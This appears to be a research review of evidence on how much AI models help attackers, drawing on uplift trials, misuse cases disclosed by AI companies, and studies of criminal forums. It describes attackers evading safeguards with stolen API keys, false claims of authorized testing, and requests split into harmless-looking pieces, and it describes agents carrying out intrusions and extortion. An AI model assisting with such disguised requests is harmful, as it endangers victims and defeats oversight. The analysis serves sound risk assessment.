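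On their first attempt, three of the five people with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If the model had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the model's favor about one time in four. After a second attempt, four of the people with the model had succeeded. The total for those without it is unclear, because *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* gives it as three but describes only two successes.

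Whenever participants got stuck, an expert gave them brief guidance, sometimes by helping them write another prompt. A lone attacker would not have this considerable advantage. The guidance may also have reduced the difference between the groups by helping people who had no model to consult. Like low-resource attackers, the participants lacked laboratory experience, but they worked at one of the world's leading research institutions and received all the materials for a task that a technician had already tested.

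An earlier version of the setup let volunteers talk to the model and show it video, but they found this distracting and mostly went back to text. The model also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. An experienced scientist would dismiss that advice, but a novice might spend a while looking for the button.

The Los Alamos researchers recommend tasks that few or no people can complete without a model, because easier tasks leave little room for uplift. But a task can also be too hard. In the larger laboratory trial, hardly anyone succeeded even with a model, so 153 participants were too few to detect uplift. Dividing the work into steps, which the Los Alamos researchers also recommend, partly solves this problem.

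### Company trials with specialists

AI companies have run their own uplift trials and published the results in system cards. Anthropic's trials in early 2025 asked novices to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues note that the results contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4, but criticize earlier trials for having as few as eight to ten participants. In one of Anthropic's trials that year, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

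Anthropic has since run trials with specialists. In a trial of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, biologists with doctorate-level training scored about twice as high on a task about reconstructing a virus with the model as with only the internet. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial with 33 participants, also at doctorate level. Those with models earned an average of 64 percent of the available points, compared with 37 percent for those without. Graders still didn't consider any of the plans fully workable.

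These trials suit Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns well-resourced teams, but they provide little evidence about someone using a chat window. The specialists also produce only a written plan, so they never face the practical problems that stopped most of the novices in Active Site's laboratory. Anthropic's exercise for the newer Mythos 5.2 had the same limitations and no comparison group.

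### Experienced hackers with a coding agent

Computer intrusion is easier to study realistically than biology because researchers can build a whole network for participants to attack. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, did this with 40 people who had experience in penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers paired participants with similar experience and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI agent.

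The agent was Claude Code, a ready-made programming tool, running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers chose this model partly because it rarely refused to help with authorized testing. Everyone had eight hours to attack identical copies of a simulated network. They knew where to start and which parts of the network they could test, but nothing about what was inside.

People with the agent found an average of 15.3 weaknesses, compared with 5.6 for those without it. They also did better in 18 of the 20 pairs on a score that gave more weight to serious weaknesses. Thirteen of them found weaknesses in the internal network, while only three people without the agent did. However, the best score came from someone working without AI.

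The researchers also ran the agent once on its own. It found 22 weaknesses, more than the average participant who used it, but never got into the internal network. The transcripts suggest that people could help by telling the agent to keep looking after it concluded that it had run out of options. One participant did this and eventually reached the internal network. Another accepted a similar conclusion and stopped.

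A novice might well have stopped too. People who intervened more often tended to score higher, although this doesn't prove that intervening was the cause. Stronger models may need less of this guidance. GPT-6.2 Astra needed none on AISI's Zero Energy test, though that test used a different network and different rules.

The agent also had drawbacks. Fifteen of the 20 people who used it tested parts of the network that were off limits, compared with two of the 20 who worked without it. This could get a professional into serious trouble, and although a criminal has no permission to exceed, the unnecessary activity could still alert defenders. Experts also rejected about a quarter of the weaknesses reported by people with the agent, compared with roughly a fifth of those reported by the other group. The agent increased the number of reported weaknesses much more than the proportion that were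 wrong.

The comparison may exaggerate how much the agent would add in practice, because the control group could not use AI at all. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, and 95 percent had used AI models for this work in the past year.

The survey offers some support for assuming that people use models the way developers do, at least if they are skilled. More than half of the respondents who used AI relied mainly on general coding agents, and only about 9 percent relied mainly on a chatbot. But these were volunteers from security communities, nearly all of them apparently in mainland China, and the survey had no questions about crime. Most of them still stepped in at important points and checked the results.

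The trial's participants match a low-resource attacker poorly on skill but quite well on cost. Using the model cost roughly $7.50 per participant, about 5 percent of what each earned, and nobody had to build a custom scaffold. The trial supplied the target network, just as the biology trial supplied the laboratory. The goal of finding as many weaknesses as possible suits a professional tester better than a thief, who needs only one way in.

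Other human studies in this field also mostly involve people with relevant skills. According to Yu and colleagues, Tang and colleagues found in 2026 that security expertise and skill with AI affected how well contestants in a live hacking competition worked with models. Basque and colleagues found that the benefit of using models to analyze software varied with expertise, and that unreliable answers could cancel it out. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that Amazon combined automated tests of the model with studies of experts.

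Meta's 2024 trial recruited its participants from the company's own staff, a practice that McCaslin and colleagues warn about. To learn what a low-resource attacker could do, researchers would have to give the agent from the 2026 trial to people who have never tried to break into a network.

### The trials on the six points of comparison

| Point of comparison | Eight-week laboratory trial | Computer-based biology trial | Los Alamos pilot | Penetration-testing trial |
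|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 153 laboratory novices, mostly undergraduates | 10 people mostly from non-scientific fields, and 47 with technical backgrounds who could program | 10 employees of a national laboratory, new to laboratory biology | 40 people with penetration-testing experience |
| Access to models | Leading models from three companies, without safety filters | Several leading models, with safeguards on | OpenAI's o1 | A low-cost DeepSeek model that rarely refused |
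| Skill and setup | A four-hour course, then use through a browser | One tool connected to several models; some participants had tested models before | Text prompts, with an expert nearby | A ready-made coding agent |
| Time and resources | 156 hours in a stocked laboratory, with no outside help | 90 minutes to 13 hours per problem | About three days, two attempts and all materials supplied | Eight hours on a supplied network |
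| Task and goal | Laboratory tasks resembling the stages of making a virus | Written questions and programming problems | Make harmless bacteria produce a protein | Find as many weaknesses as possible |
| Measure of success | Samples that met a set standard | Correct answers | Detection of the protein | Weaknesses that experts confirmed and graded |

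## Misuse cases disclosed by AI companies

Real attackers set their own tasks, unlike the volunteers in a trial. AI companies can sometimes watch these attackers, because every request to a model hosted by a company passes through its systems. Several companies ban the attackers they catch and publish some of the cases.

A case may start when an automated filter flags a conversation, an investigator searches for misuse, or an outsider sends a tip. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) credits one tip to researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, and another to OpenAI. Investigators then link related accounts, try to identify who runs them, ban the accounts and choose which cases to make public.

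Anthropic released these cases on September 10, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. They cover activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from hacking and dating scams to missile software. Anthropic warns that they "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel activity it found. The cases can therefore show what some attackers have done with a model, but not how many attackers work that way.

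### Who is missing from the record

Attackers who use a model heavily for weeks are much easier to notice than those who send a few ordinary-looking questions, and they make better case studies. A few such questions may never trigger a filter, and if they do, they give an investigator little to write about. Published reports would probably omit both someone who gave up after an evening and someone who quickly got the one answer he needed.

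Investigators also find more where they look harder. For biology, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search like that finds professional scientists but has little chance of finding a lone amateur with a grudge. Anthropic also doesn't offer its models in China, Russia or Iran, so using them there breaks its rules and gives the company another reason to investigate.

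Careless attackers are easier to identify, too. Several Iranian propagandists hid their location but named their own institutions while talking to Claude. Anthropic thinks attackers who openly state bad intentions are often unsophisticated, since more careful ones would make each request look harmless. The disclosed cases may therefore leave out the most careful attackers as well as the least active ones.

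The largest gap in these disclosures concerns open-weight models, because their developers can't see how people use them. Anthropic has occasionally seen signs of such use. In one case, a consultant used Claude to write the software for a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned him.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. OpenAI learned what happened next only because the same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. The reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway, and they described other operations that used locally run models.

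The published cases also lag behind the newest models. Apart from one case in which an AI lab was copying a model's outputs, none of Anthropic's September cases involved Fable or Mythos, its strongest models. (Police files and criminal forums capture a somewhat different set of people.)

### Attackers with agents

Some of the attackers in Anthropic's September cases worked much like developers. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacker with a political cause attacked European political parties, news outlets, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacker had broken into at least 14.

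The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month without paying for the model by using stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a paid AI service. Claude managed a group of agents that surveyed targets, reviewed code and checked findings. It also helped develop an attack that exploited a previously undocumented flaw and worked on at least four websites. The hacktivist stole data including donor and member records, and published a search engine where anyone could look up people affiliated with the targeted political movement.

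This person had no staff and a very small budget, but may already have been skilled. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" hacktivists into advanced threats, but doesn't report what this person could do before using AI. Someone who builds a tool to find stolen keys and then manages a team of agents has more in common with an engineer who leaves an agent running overnight than with someone using a chat window.

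The same goes for a group of Chinese-speaking hackers who probably live in Changsha, in southern China. Two of them were undergraduates in a school of computer and communication engineering, and one of the two had already interned at a security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another. They look quite like the "talented Computer Science undergrad" in Magic's safety framework, although nothing suggests they had a million dollars' worth of computing.

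The Changsha group had lead agents divide the work among many other agents. It saved target lists and standing instructions between sessions, and some of its research continued while the hackers were away. The hackers mostly built the workflows and read the results, and became more directly involved once they had a way into a network. They targeted about fifty organizations, took student data from an education company and got into a retailer's live systems. They also found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in their own lab, which means they could check the model's output as a developer would.

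A third group was mainly after money. Anthropic suspects that the group's members were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One member broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. That member also collected login tokens for more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

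These criminals often gave the agent a general goal and let it break that goal into technical tasks, so their use only partly matched the way developers use models. Anthropic thinks that in many cases they didn't understand the systems they were stealing from. They handled the business side themselves, including making extortion demands and selling stolen data.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an earlier criminal who also delegated some of the business work. This person used the programming agent Claude Code against at least 17 organizations in about a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. In a file of saved instructions, the criminal described how the agent should work and falsely claimed that the work was authorized security testing. Claude helped decide which data to take, analyzed the victims' finances and suggested ransoms, which ranged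 from $75,000 to about $500,000. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid.

Some attackers outside hacking also use models the way developers do. Members of a weapons cell in northern Yemen ran several copies of Claude at once, one to write guidance software, another to do research and a third to review the code. They already had expertise and hardware. According to Anthropic, they test-fired a guided rocket, the test apparently failed, and within hours they were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Despite working like a software team, they had the kind of practical trouble that stopped most of the novices in Active Site's laboratory.

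### Stolen access and ready-made scaffolds

An attacker with little money can come closer to matching a developer's setup by stealing access to models. When an attacker uses a stolen API key, the key's owner is billed for the computing and the attack looks like the owner's work. ShinyHunters affiliates stole one victim's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

An attacker with a monthly subscription may run out of attempts quickly, but one with a supply of stolen API keys can make many more, at least until the owners notice the bill or the company cuts off the keys. A test that allows hundreds of attempts is therefore more realistic for an attacker with little money than it might seem.

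Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking extortionist who obtained keys from an AI vendor's test environment and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The extortionist was hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed. The stolen keys gave the extortionist the same access as paying customers, but not access to the unreleased or unprotected versions that companies use in their own tests.

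People can also buy access from unofficial resellers, but they may not get the model they paid for. One group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. A low-resource attacker who can't tell one model from another would be easy to deceive in this way.

Scaffolds have also become easier to get. Anyone can download one that supplies much of the structure for an autonomous attack, and several operations in the September cases used such scaffolds or modified versions of them. The hacktivist and the Russian-speaking extortionist both used publicly available ones.

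Anthropic's conclusion that we should assume any motivated attacker has these capabilities is stronger than its cases support. The people it describes could generally obtain keys, install software and keep a group of agents running, and none of the cases clearly shows someone without technical skills downloading a framework and succeeding with it. Even the experienced hackers in the penetration-testing trial sometimes had to push their agent to continue. Public frameworks probably help people who have some technical skill but no team much more than they help complete beginners.

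### Models that fill one job

Other attackers used the model for narrower tasks. Anthropic banned four accounts whose users produced material for Russian state media. One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, had Claude turn Moldovan news and social media posts into articles in Russian. Another, who worked for a state-owned outlet, had it write captions and scripts for live broadcasts.

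In these cases, people used Claude as a kind of sub-editor but chose the stories and set the political line themselves. The outlets already had professional editors and an audience. The published pieces that Anthropic could match to Claude's text ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy that was broadcast. The biological, chemical and cyber tests discussed here don't cover propaganda, but these cases show that someone can be very good at a harmful job and not need a scaffold.

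Propagandists with little money may still automate their work. One person in rural Bangladesh wrote a program that had Claude produce fake news in fixed batches, and rotated through 29 accounts to keep it running. The program generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. Anthropic found videos on several channels that matched this output, but found no evidence that they reached a wider audience.

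The dating scam in the September cases was a much bigger business. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages, nearly a hundred per person, without anyone directing the conversations.

The studio hired people to do what Claude couldn't, such as live video calls, and used other companies' models to edit pictures and suggest replies for those workers. As a professional software developer, it used models the way developers do. But Claude's part was ordinary conversation, which any recent chatbot can easily do. The studio's harder problems were getting its apps through store reviews and keeping customers from becoming suspicious.

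The five biological cases all involved working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. One was a researcher outside the United States who hid their location and spent several weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such research could help people spot a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help someone create a dangerous strain.

Anthropic's filters blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two weaker ones. Over thousands of messages, Claude helped with study design, data analysis, the scientific literature and writing. Anthropic judged this help limited and mostly clerical. The researcher kept control of the project and would have had to do any laboratory work, probably with samples the group already had.

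In another case, a customer of an unofficial reseller used a newer model, Opus 5, to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and the filters didn't stop it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

Both scientists had institutional support, so we can learn little from their cases about the people with "basic technical backgrounds" in Anthropic's lower threshold for biological weapons. None of the published cases involves a novice trying to make a biological weapon. Such people may be very rare, the filters may stop them at the first request, they may use other models, or Anthropic may prefer not to write about them.

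The clearest examples of unskilled people using a chatbot come from the 2025 Anthropic report. North Korean workers with false identities had taken remote programming jobs at Western technology companies, and they asked Claude for help with basic code, emails and American expressions. Anthropic concluded that they couldn't do the work without it. Unlike most attackers, they could learn about their mistakes from employers who reviewed their code, which is a bit like having a test marked against an answer key.

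### The 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can't show which kind of use is more common. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches what each account did to a public catalog of attack techniques.

Four-fifths of the accounts used Claude Code, and most of those used it to prepare for an attack. About 67 percent had the model write malware, while only 6.5 percent used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Although the choice of tool seems to support the assumption that attackers work like developers, it doesn't show how much of the attack the model performed, because a person can use a programming agent to write one script and then carry out the attack by hand.

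The sample may also overrepresent agent users. Guru and colleagues included only accounts for which they had enough detail to identify the techniques. Agents leave long records of commands, so their users may have been more likely to be included than people who asked a chatbot a few questions.

Guru and colleagues then gave each account a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for the model's ability to help, including the type of interface, and up to 30 for the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase, though they also saw more low- and mid-skill attackers asking for help during live attacks.

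Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic's explanation is that AI now does technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves.

That may be right, but Guru and colleagues' measure of skill makes it hard to be sure. Claude graded each attacker's skill from their prompts and use of tools, so it might have mistaken a beginner whose agent did something advanced for an expert, or an expert who typed short, lazy instructions for a beginner. Such mistakes would make the link between skill and technique look weaker even if AI had changed nothing. There is also no similar set of attackers from before AI models, so we don't know how strong the link used to be.

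The same problem also affects the finding that skill has a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score. The square of 0.28 is about 0.08, so measured skill accounts for roughly 8 percent of the variation in the rest of the score, though actual skill might account for more.

Guru and colleagues found no clear difference in overall risk between people who used chat, an API or a programming agent. This is a little surprising because the risk score gives extra points for using an API or agent, so chat users presumably scored higher on other factors. The result suggests that testers shouldn't dismiss someone just because they use chat.

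However, the scaffold seems to have mattered a great deal in the case with the maximum score of 100, a state-sponsored spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The campaign used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. It differed from them in having a scaffold that let Claude carry out many stages in a row and decide what to try next, while people set the overall direction and controlled the final theft of data. Giving the model a good scaffold is realistic in a test meant to catch attacks on this scale.

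### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have found

In OpenAI's published cases, attackers tend to use the model as an assistant. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that attackers mostly used AI to make their existing work more efficient, not to build new workflows around it. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of accounts that overlapped with known China-linked hackers and used ChatGPT to support phishing and write scripts. OpenAI saw no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive abilities, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025).

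OpenAI's February 2026 cases included scammers, probably in Cambodia, who posed as law firms and offered to recover money lost in earlier scams. They most often used ChatGPT to translate messages. Another network, also probably in Cambodia, had a chatbot play a flirtatious receptionist before human workers took over the conversation. Its workers also asked ChatGPT for help with accounts, daily reports and their website. In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), accounts in an influence operation combined writing posts with small programming jobs, such as automating logins and tidying lists of usernames.

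OpenAI has more recently reported on a scam operation in the Cambodian city of Poipet and on Russians who were promoting a dubious think tank, the latter covered by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*. In October 2026, the company banned another Russian group, which ran a fake research center in Latin America. This was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that it rated Category 5 for impact. Yet the group mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and OpenAI mostly didn't see it creating campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operation's reach apparently came much more from its fake institution and unwitting local staff than from the model.

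Google's records of attempts to misuse Gemini, which Rodriguez and colleagues analyzed, support the same conclusion. Anthropic's September cases include a Russian espionage group that used AI to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. Microsoft's July 2026 account of the group describes how it stole data and delivered the malware, which helps confirm that the operation was real.

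Anthropic agrees that the methods are mostly familiar. Its September cases relied on stolen passwords, outdated equipment, phishing and other things defenders already knew about. The Changsha group and the hacktivist found new flaws but used them in recognizable kinds of attack. The Next Web described the attacks in the cyber cases as cheaper rather than new.

The companies' reports differ more in how much of the work the model does. In most of Anthropic's September cyber cases, Claude carried out or coordinated the attack, whereas OpenAI's examples mainly involve writing, translation and small pieces of code. This difference may come from which cases each company reported and when they happened. Anthropic deliberately chose novel cases, and many of OpenAI's involve scams and propaganda, which need less programming. Some of OpenAI's cyber findings also date from 2025, when agents were weaker.

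Anthropic and OpenAI largely agree when they describe the same kind of activity. Anthropic found that most influence operations reached few real people, and that the widest reach came through state broadcasters. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, which it attributed mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

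In these cases, how attackers use a model seems to depend largely on their goal. People who break into networks have good reason to use agents, because their work involves many technical steps with quick feedback. A propagandist or a romance scammer needs fluent text and a way to reach people. Assuming developer-style use is therefore reasonable for the capable network intruders in these reports, but not for many of the others.

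### Why companies might tell it this way

Companies have a stake in how the misuse cases they publish are received. A dramatic case makes the model look powerful and the company look vigilant, and it can also support a policy the company already favors. Anthropic, for example, uses its biological cases to argue that only programs for vetted users can safely offer the strongest biological capabilities, and it already runs such a program. In a long part of the same publication, Anthropic accuses Chinese competitors of copying Claude's abilities.

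Companies have reason to play down their failures. Anthropic stresses several times that hackers stole keys from its customers, not from its own systems. But it also publishes some unflattering details. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards did worse when the developer split the work into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic also banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to its models, but the operator returned within days.

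Outside evidence can help check that a case is real. Journalists had already investigated a surveillance company that appears in Anthropic's cases, and the FBI warned about the fake law firms in OpenAI's. But such sources rarely show how much the model contributed, because only the AI company has the full conversations.

The companies' interests probably affect how they interpret incidents more than the basic facts they report. If Anthropic invented the number of organizations a hacktivist broke into, the victims and other investigators might contradict it, but nobody outside the company can easily contradict the claim that AI turned the hacktivist into an advanced threat.

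### Did the model make the difference?

In its September cases, Anthropic defines uplift as the additional harm that AI made possible, and judges it by an operation's speed, scale and depth. Investigators have no comparison group, so they have to imagine what the same attacker would have done without AI.

The hacktivist broke into 14 of 42 targets, but any estimate of how much AI helped depends on what the hacktivist is assumed to have been capable of without it. If they would have had time to attack only 6 organizations in the month and would have got into 2, their success rate would have been the same, one in three, but AI multiplied the number of victims by seven. If they were already fast and skilled enough to get into 10 of the 42, AI increased the number of victims by only 40 percent. Both scenarios are consistent with the facts Anthropic has published.

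Attackers who rely heavily on a model may or may not be able to do the work without it. The 2025 report describes a British criminal who sold ransomware kits for $400 to $1,200, and Anthropic concluded that he was apparently unable to build them without Claude. The same report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who knew Windows very well but still left most of the programming to Claude. People who can't write the code and people who choose not to may send similar requests. Basic questions, like those the North Korean workers asked, are better evidence of a lack of skill, although those workers might have managed with a different model or a colleague's help.

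The table sets out how well the evidence supports several of the companies' claims.

| Case | What the company concluded | Best evidence | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hacktivist | AI closed the gap between a small operation and an advanced threat | One person got into at least 14 organizations | The hacktivist may already have been skilled |
| British ransomware seller | He depended on Claude to build the product | He needed help with complex parts and with fixing problems | He may have been saving time |
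| North Korean workers | They couldn't do their jobs without AI | They asked very basic questions | Another model or a colleague might have been enough |
| 832 banned accounts | AI is helping attackers do riskier things | Riskier accounts became more common | Detection improved, and Claude graded the attackers' skill |
| Bird flu researcher | Claude gave limited, mostly clerical help | Investigators read the exchanges and knew the models were weak | Useful ideas may have had effects that Anthropic couldn't see |
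| Posts from the same AI-written batch | AI content wasn't the decisive factor | Their audiences differed enormously | AI may still have made it cheaper to produce so many posts |

A few cases come closer to a real comparison. In one, Anthropic describes a Chinese unit that collected intelligence on religious groups. Several teams of analysts once did this work, and a single office with an AI assistant now produces thousands of investigations a month. This before-and-after comparison is limited because Anthropic gives no figures for the earlier output, and the unit may have changed in other ways.

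The campaign against Japan's prime minister is evidence in the other direction. ChatGPT refused to plan it, and the people behind it apparently went ahead anyway, so they didn't need that particular model. But they may have used another one, which would show how easily they could switch models, not how they would have managed without AI.

Companies could learn more from records they already have. When filters restrict some users to weaker models, as they did with the bird flu researcher, investigators could compare those users' progress with that of similar people using stronger models. Companies could also publish how many attacks failed, how many people stopped after a refusal, and how many of those who continued were using an agent. Those figures would include some of the people who gave up after an evening, but not anyone running a model on their own computer.

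## Evidence from criminal forums, police and courts

Many criminals discuss their work on online forums, where they swap methods, sell tools and complain. Researchers can read these discussions without help from an AI company. Police and court records cover people who planned or carried out violence. These sources rarely include as much of a conversation with a model as an AI company's logs do, but the companies had no say in what they contain.

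The most extensive forum study is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026). It draws on CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums. The title refers to two possible futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex," AI agents let one person do what now takes a gang. In "Vibercrime," named after vibe coding (describing a program to a model and letting it write the code), AI brings in more beginners and makes existing coders somewhat more productive, but criminal businesses work much as before. The researchers concluded that even this second, more modest scenario may exaggerate what has happened so far.

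### How the researchers chose what to read

They searched for terms such as "GPT," "Claude" and "vibe coding," and found 808,526 threads (discussions of one or more posts) up to December 10, 2025. They dropped threads from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, leaving 97,895. The search terms also included ordinary words like "model" and "prompt," so many of these threads probably had little to do with AI.

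There were too many threads to read closely, so the researchers took three samples. They picked 300 threads at random and another 300 at random from topics a computer program had identified. The third sample was 2,603 threads that an open-weight model had selected as discussions of vibe coding. Two researchers analyzed the combined sample for recurring themes, and one of them then read more than 20,000 other discussions.

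About 80 percent of the sample the model chose was relevant, but it consisted mostly of long discussions of AI-assisted programming. The other two samples contained far more common uses that the model had missed completely because the researchers hadn't known to ask about them. Anyone who searched the forums only for developer-style use would have found plenty and might have thought it was typical.

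The study is better at showing how people use AI than how many do. The topic-sorting program found 11 topics about AI, which never drew more than 100 new threads a month. The true number is probably higher, because when the researchers checked the program against six boards devoted to AI, it failed to assign 43.7 percent of the threads to any topic.

### What beginners and skilled users got out of AI

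Beginners found little use for coding assistants compared with ready-made scripts. Forum members sell these scripts, or give them away once they have become less effective, and a beginner can run one without understanding it. Using a coding assistant takes more knowledge. One forum user warned that people who don't know the basics can't tell which part of their code has broken and struggle even to ask the model to fix it, much like the man at the chat window with his error message.

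People who could already program were more positive about models. They used them to save time on routine code, instead of searching the web for an error or copying someone else's solution. Much of this work wasn't criminal, because forum members also have day jobs and hobbies. Hughes, Collier and Thomas found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new software flaw or to make malware much better. Some hackers in the cases Anthropic disclosed did find new flaws, so the forums don't show everything that skilled attackers can do.

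The most common criminal uses had little to do with hacking. People filled websites with AI-written text to earn advertising money, or sold AI-written e-books, often making no more than a few hundred dollars a week. Romance scammers used models to write messages and clone voices. Even these schemes took a lot of manual work to edit the text and keep accounts from being banned. One seller offered to turn photographs of women into fake nudes for a dollar each. The researchers think such harassment deserves more urgent attention than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime, but a test of computer intrusion wouldn't cover it.

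### What changed in 2026

The original sample ended in December 2025, just before coding agents became much more popular. An updated version of the paper separately covers the forums up to mid-2026. From January onward, large numbers of forum users took up Claude for programming, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry.

Forum users mostly used AI to write the ordinary code that any online business needs. Newcomers complained a lot, and the researchers concluded that getting anything useful out of the tools still took substantial expertise. Others announced projects they had finished with AI, but then couldn't find a way to make money from them. Discussions of agents were largely about using them to handle dull administrative work and run fake accounts.

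Both versions reach much the same conclusions in different words. The abstract of the version accepted for an academic workshop says AI isn't widely used as a "skill multiplier" for code specific to cybercrime. The version with the 2026 material leaves this out of its abstract but still concludes that AI isn't widely lowering the skill barrier for such code.

The update offers some support for the assumption that attackers use models the way developers do. Forum members who could program adopted the same tool as professional developers in the same months, and they also ended up with code that nobody understood well enough to maintain. The assumption fits the newcomers much less well.

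### Why a demonstration may not predict adoption

Security researchers often bypass a model's safeguards in a laboratory and show that it can help with part of an attack. Hughes, Collier and Thomas argue that these demonstrations are a poor guide to what criminals will adopt. Criminals switch to a new method only if they find it cheaper or more profitable than their old one, and a model that can write a working script has little appeal to someone who already has such a script.

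Their argument also rests on how cybercrime businesses operate. Much of the technical work is already automated, and success depends more on administration, advertising and dealing with customers. A tool that transforms a software company may therefore do much less for a criminal business. The researchers warn against assuming that criminals will adopt AI for technical tasks as the software industry has. This is close to accusing others of mirror-imaging, although they don't use the term.

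Habit and community also affect whether hackers use AI. Hackers on these forums gain status from technical skill, and some look down on people who let a model do the work. Others accept AI by treating its use as a new skill that only experienced hackers can master. Beginners often want to learn from other hackers and be accepted by them, and many dislike the idea of talking to a chatbot instead.

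Safeguards also hindered forum users, who complained after late 2024 that ways around them were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some switched to models they could run themselves, which were slower and less capable. The researchers took this as evidence that safeguards work, in that they make it harder to build a business on misuse.

They may still fail to stop an individual. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that US government investigators posing as ordinary users got four leading chatbots to help plan attacks. A scam business needs a method that works thousands of times, but a lone attacker may need a chatbot to help only once.

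The argument about adoption is a good reason to doubt that a striking demonstration will soon change ordinary cybercrime, but a single unusual attacker might still cause severe harm without starting a trend. The hacktivist in Anthropic's September cases, for example, didn't need other criminals to find the method profitable.

Terrorism researchers have had a similar debate. Broekaret and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, accept that new technology has often helped terrorists, for example when they recruited through social media. But they dispute the assumption that any new destructive tactic it makes possible must transform terrorism.

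### What a forum can't show

CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join, so it reveals little about invitation-only groups. Criminals have also been moving away from these forums, and Hughes, Pastrana and colleagues (2024) note in a research survey that cybercrime communities increasingly use mobile chat apps.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas expect that if people in private groups had found a much better way to commit crimes with AI, someone would have started selling tools or guides on the open forums, as happened with earlier innovations. They found almost no such market for agents that could run the logistics of a cybercrime business.

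This is reasonable evidence that no specialized criminal product exists, but weaker evidence that criminals aren't using ordinary ones. When forum users asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces, others generally told them to use the agents that AI companies already sell. A criminal market is unlikely to develop for something people can get with a normal subscription. By 2026 the researchers did see more requests and advertisements for AI-related services, including many fake offers of cheap access to Claude.

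Silence on a forum is hard to interpret. Discussion of using AI to write web articles peaked early and then declined, and the researchers suggest this was because the method worked and people no longer needed to talk about it. Discussion of chatbots made for crime also declined, apparently because they were disappointing. The researchers could tell these cases apart because they had read enough of the posts, but they couldn't have done so from a count of posts alone.

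Beginners may present a similar problem. Someone who gets a good answer from a chatbot has less reason to post a question on a forum, so the beginners who do post may be those who didn't get one. In that case, the forums would be full of frustrated beginners even if many others were doing well. The researchers' point about wanting company weakens this argument somewhat, since a satisfied beginner might still join a forum to meet people.

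Finally, some of the evidence is getting old. The researchers support their skepticism with a study in which AI tools slowed down experienced programmers in early 2025. Agents have improved a lot since then, and the forum data end before the newest ones were released.

### Fraudsters on the dark web

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, collected 373,024 posts and comments from nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a dark web discussion site, covering February 2018 to January 2026. They sorted the communities into six stages of a fraud and counted how often people mentioned AI.

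| Stage of the fraud | Posts and comments | Mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools and skills | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Getting stolen card data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud methods | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
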